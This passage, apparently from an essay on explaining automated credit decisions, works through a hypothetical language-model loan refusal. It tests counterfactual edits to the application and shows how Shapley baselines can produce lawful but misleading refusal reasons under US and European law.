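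Under the regulation's official interpretation, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. For a scoring system, the lender may choose the factors on which she fell furthest below the average of people who only just qualified, or below the average of all applicants. The comparison group serves the same purpose as the baseline in an attribution.

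In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main regulator in this area, advised that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. Lenders can't count on such guidance to last, since the bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. But the regulation itself requires specific reasons and has no exception for complex models.

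### A refused loan

Suppose a lender gives a large language model each applicant's form, credit register entry and covering letter. The model returns an estimated probability of repayment, and software automatically refuses anyone below 0.70. One applicant gets 0.62. The register lists a loan that isn't on her form. An engineer makes the model's output repeatable and runs it on edited versions of her application:

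| Change to the application | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | refused |
| The form also lists the loan | 0.74 | approved |
| The register no longer lists the loan | 0.75 | approved |
| Both of these changes | 0.61 | refused |
| Income of £31,000 instead of £28,000 | 0.71 | approved |
| Any of 50 other postcodes | at most 0.66 | refused |

The first four rows show the same pattern as the lender's check: the score falls if the two records disagree. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant four things:

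| Statement | What supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Your form and the credit register disagree about a loan." | Runs with each record changed, and with both changed | How the network compares the records |
| "With an income of £31,000, and nothing else changed, you would have been approved." | A counterfactual search, and one run to confirm the result | Whether this will still be true if the lender updates the model |
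| "We used your postcode, but none of the 50 others we tried would have changed the result." | Runs with other postcodes | Whether other details reveal where she lives and affect the score |
| "About four in ten past applicants with similar scores did not repay." | A comparison of past scores with outcomes | Why she received this score |

The first two statements could serve as reasons under both European and US law, although a US notice would need to include only that her income was too low, not the figure of £31,000. The postcode is not a principal reason for the refusal, so a US lender could probably leave it out. A European lender should mention it, because she is entitled to know which of her data it used. She can learn from the fourth statement how much confidence the score deserves, but it would not be a sufficient reason in the US, because the only reason it gives is that her score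 was too low.

The engineer could easily find the disagreement because she knew which two records to compare. If the disagreement were between two sentences in a long letter, she could use a method such as SPEX to search for combinations and then test the strongest. She could also prompt the model to explain its score, but she would have to test the explanation too. If the explanation cited a short employment history, for example, she could lengthen the history and see whether the score rose.

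### Lawful reasons that mislead

A lender can choose its reasons by an accepted method and still mislead the applicant. Suppose it calculates Shapley values for the two records. If the baseline is an applicant with no loan on either record, her form matches the baseline and gets a value of 0, while the register gets 0.62 − 0.75 = −0.13. The notice would then give "existing loan" as the reason. If the baseline is an applicant with the loan on both records, the register gets 0 and the form gets 0.62 − 0.74 = −0.12, so the notice would give "loan missing from form" instead.

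Each notice names a factor that the model used, and US law doesn't require the lender to explain how that factor affected the result. But someone who receives only the first notice may struggle to repay a loan when she could have corrected her form. Someone who receives both may repay the loan, which removes it from the register, and also declare it on her next form. The records would then disagree again, and the model would give her 0.61. The lender could prevent both mistakes by telling her that her form and the register disagree.

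Even this better reason doesn't describe how the network computes its scores, since networks that work differently could give the same ones. If "the procedure and principles actually applied" means the personal data that the lender used and how they affected the result, testing can support much of the explanation. If it means the steps inside the network, nobody can currently give a complete account of them for a large language model.

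### What the law asks and methods can't assure

The duty not to leave out a principal reason is also hard to meet, because a search that finds no other important combination doesn't prove that none exists. Discussing regulation and liability, Pafla and colleagues similarly say that explanation methods can reveal defects in a model but often can't guarantee that there are none, and that nobody has settled when an explanation is good enough.

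The Austrian case shows how far legal expectations can be from the way a language model works. A court-appointed expert listed the minimum that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose, including the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would have received the same value. This is reasonable for a points system, in which an income between £25,000 and £30,000 might always earn 12 points. A language model has no such fixed values, because the effect of an income can depend on everything else in the application.

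Another of the expert's proposals would suit a language model better. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to provide a list of the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's, so that she could check the explanation. If the lender claims that disagreement between the records lowers the score, other applications can show whether this is generally true. The scores contain other people's data, so a supervisory authority might have to check them instead. If the authority had access to the model, it could also run edits of its own choice rather than rely on the cases the lender selected.
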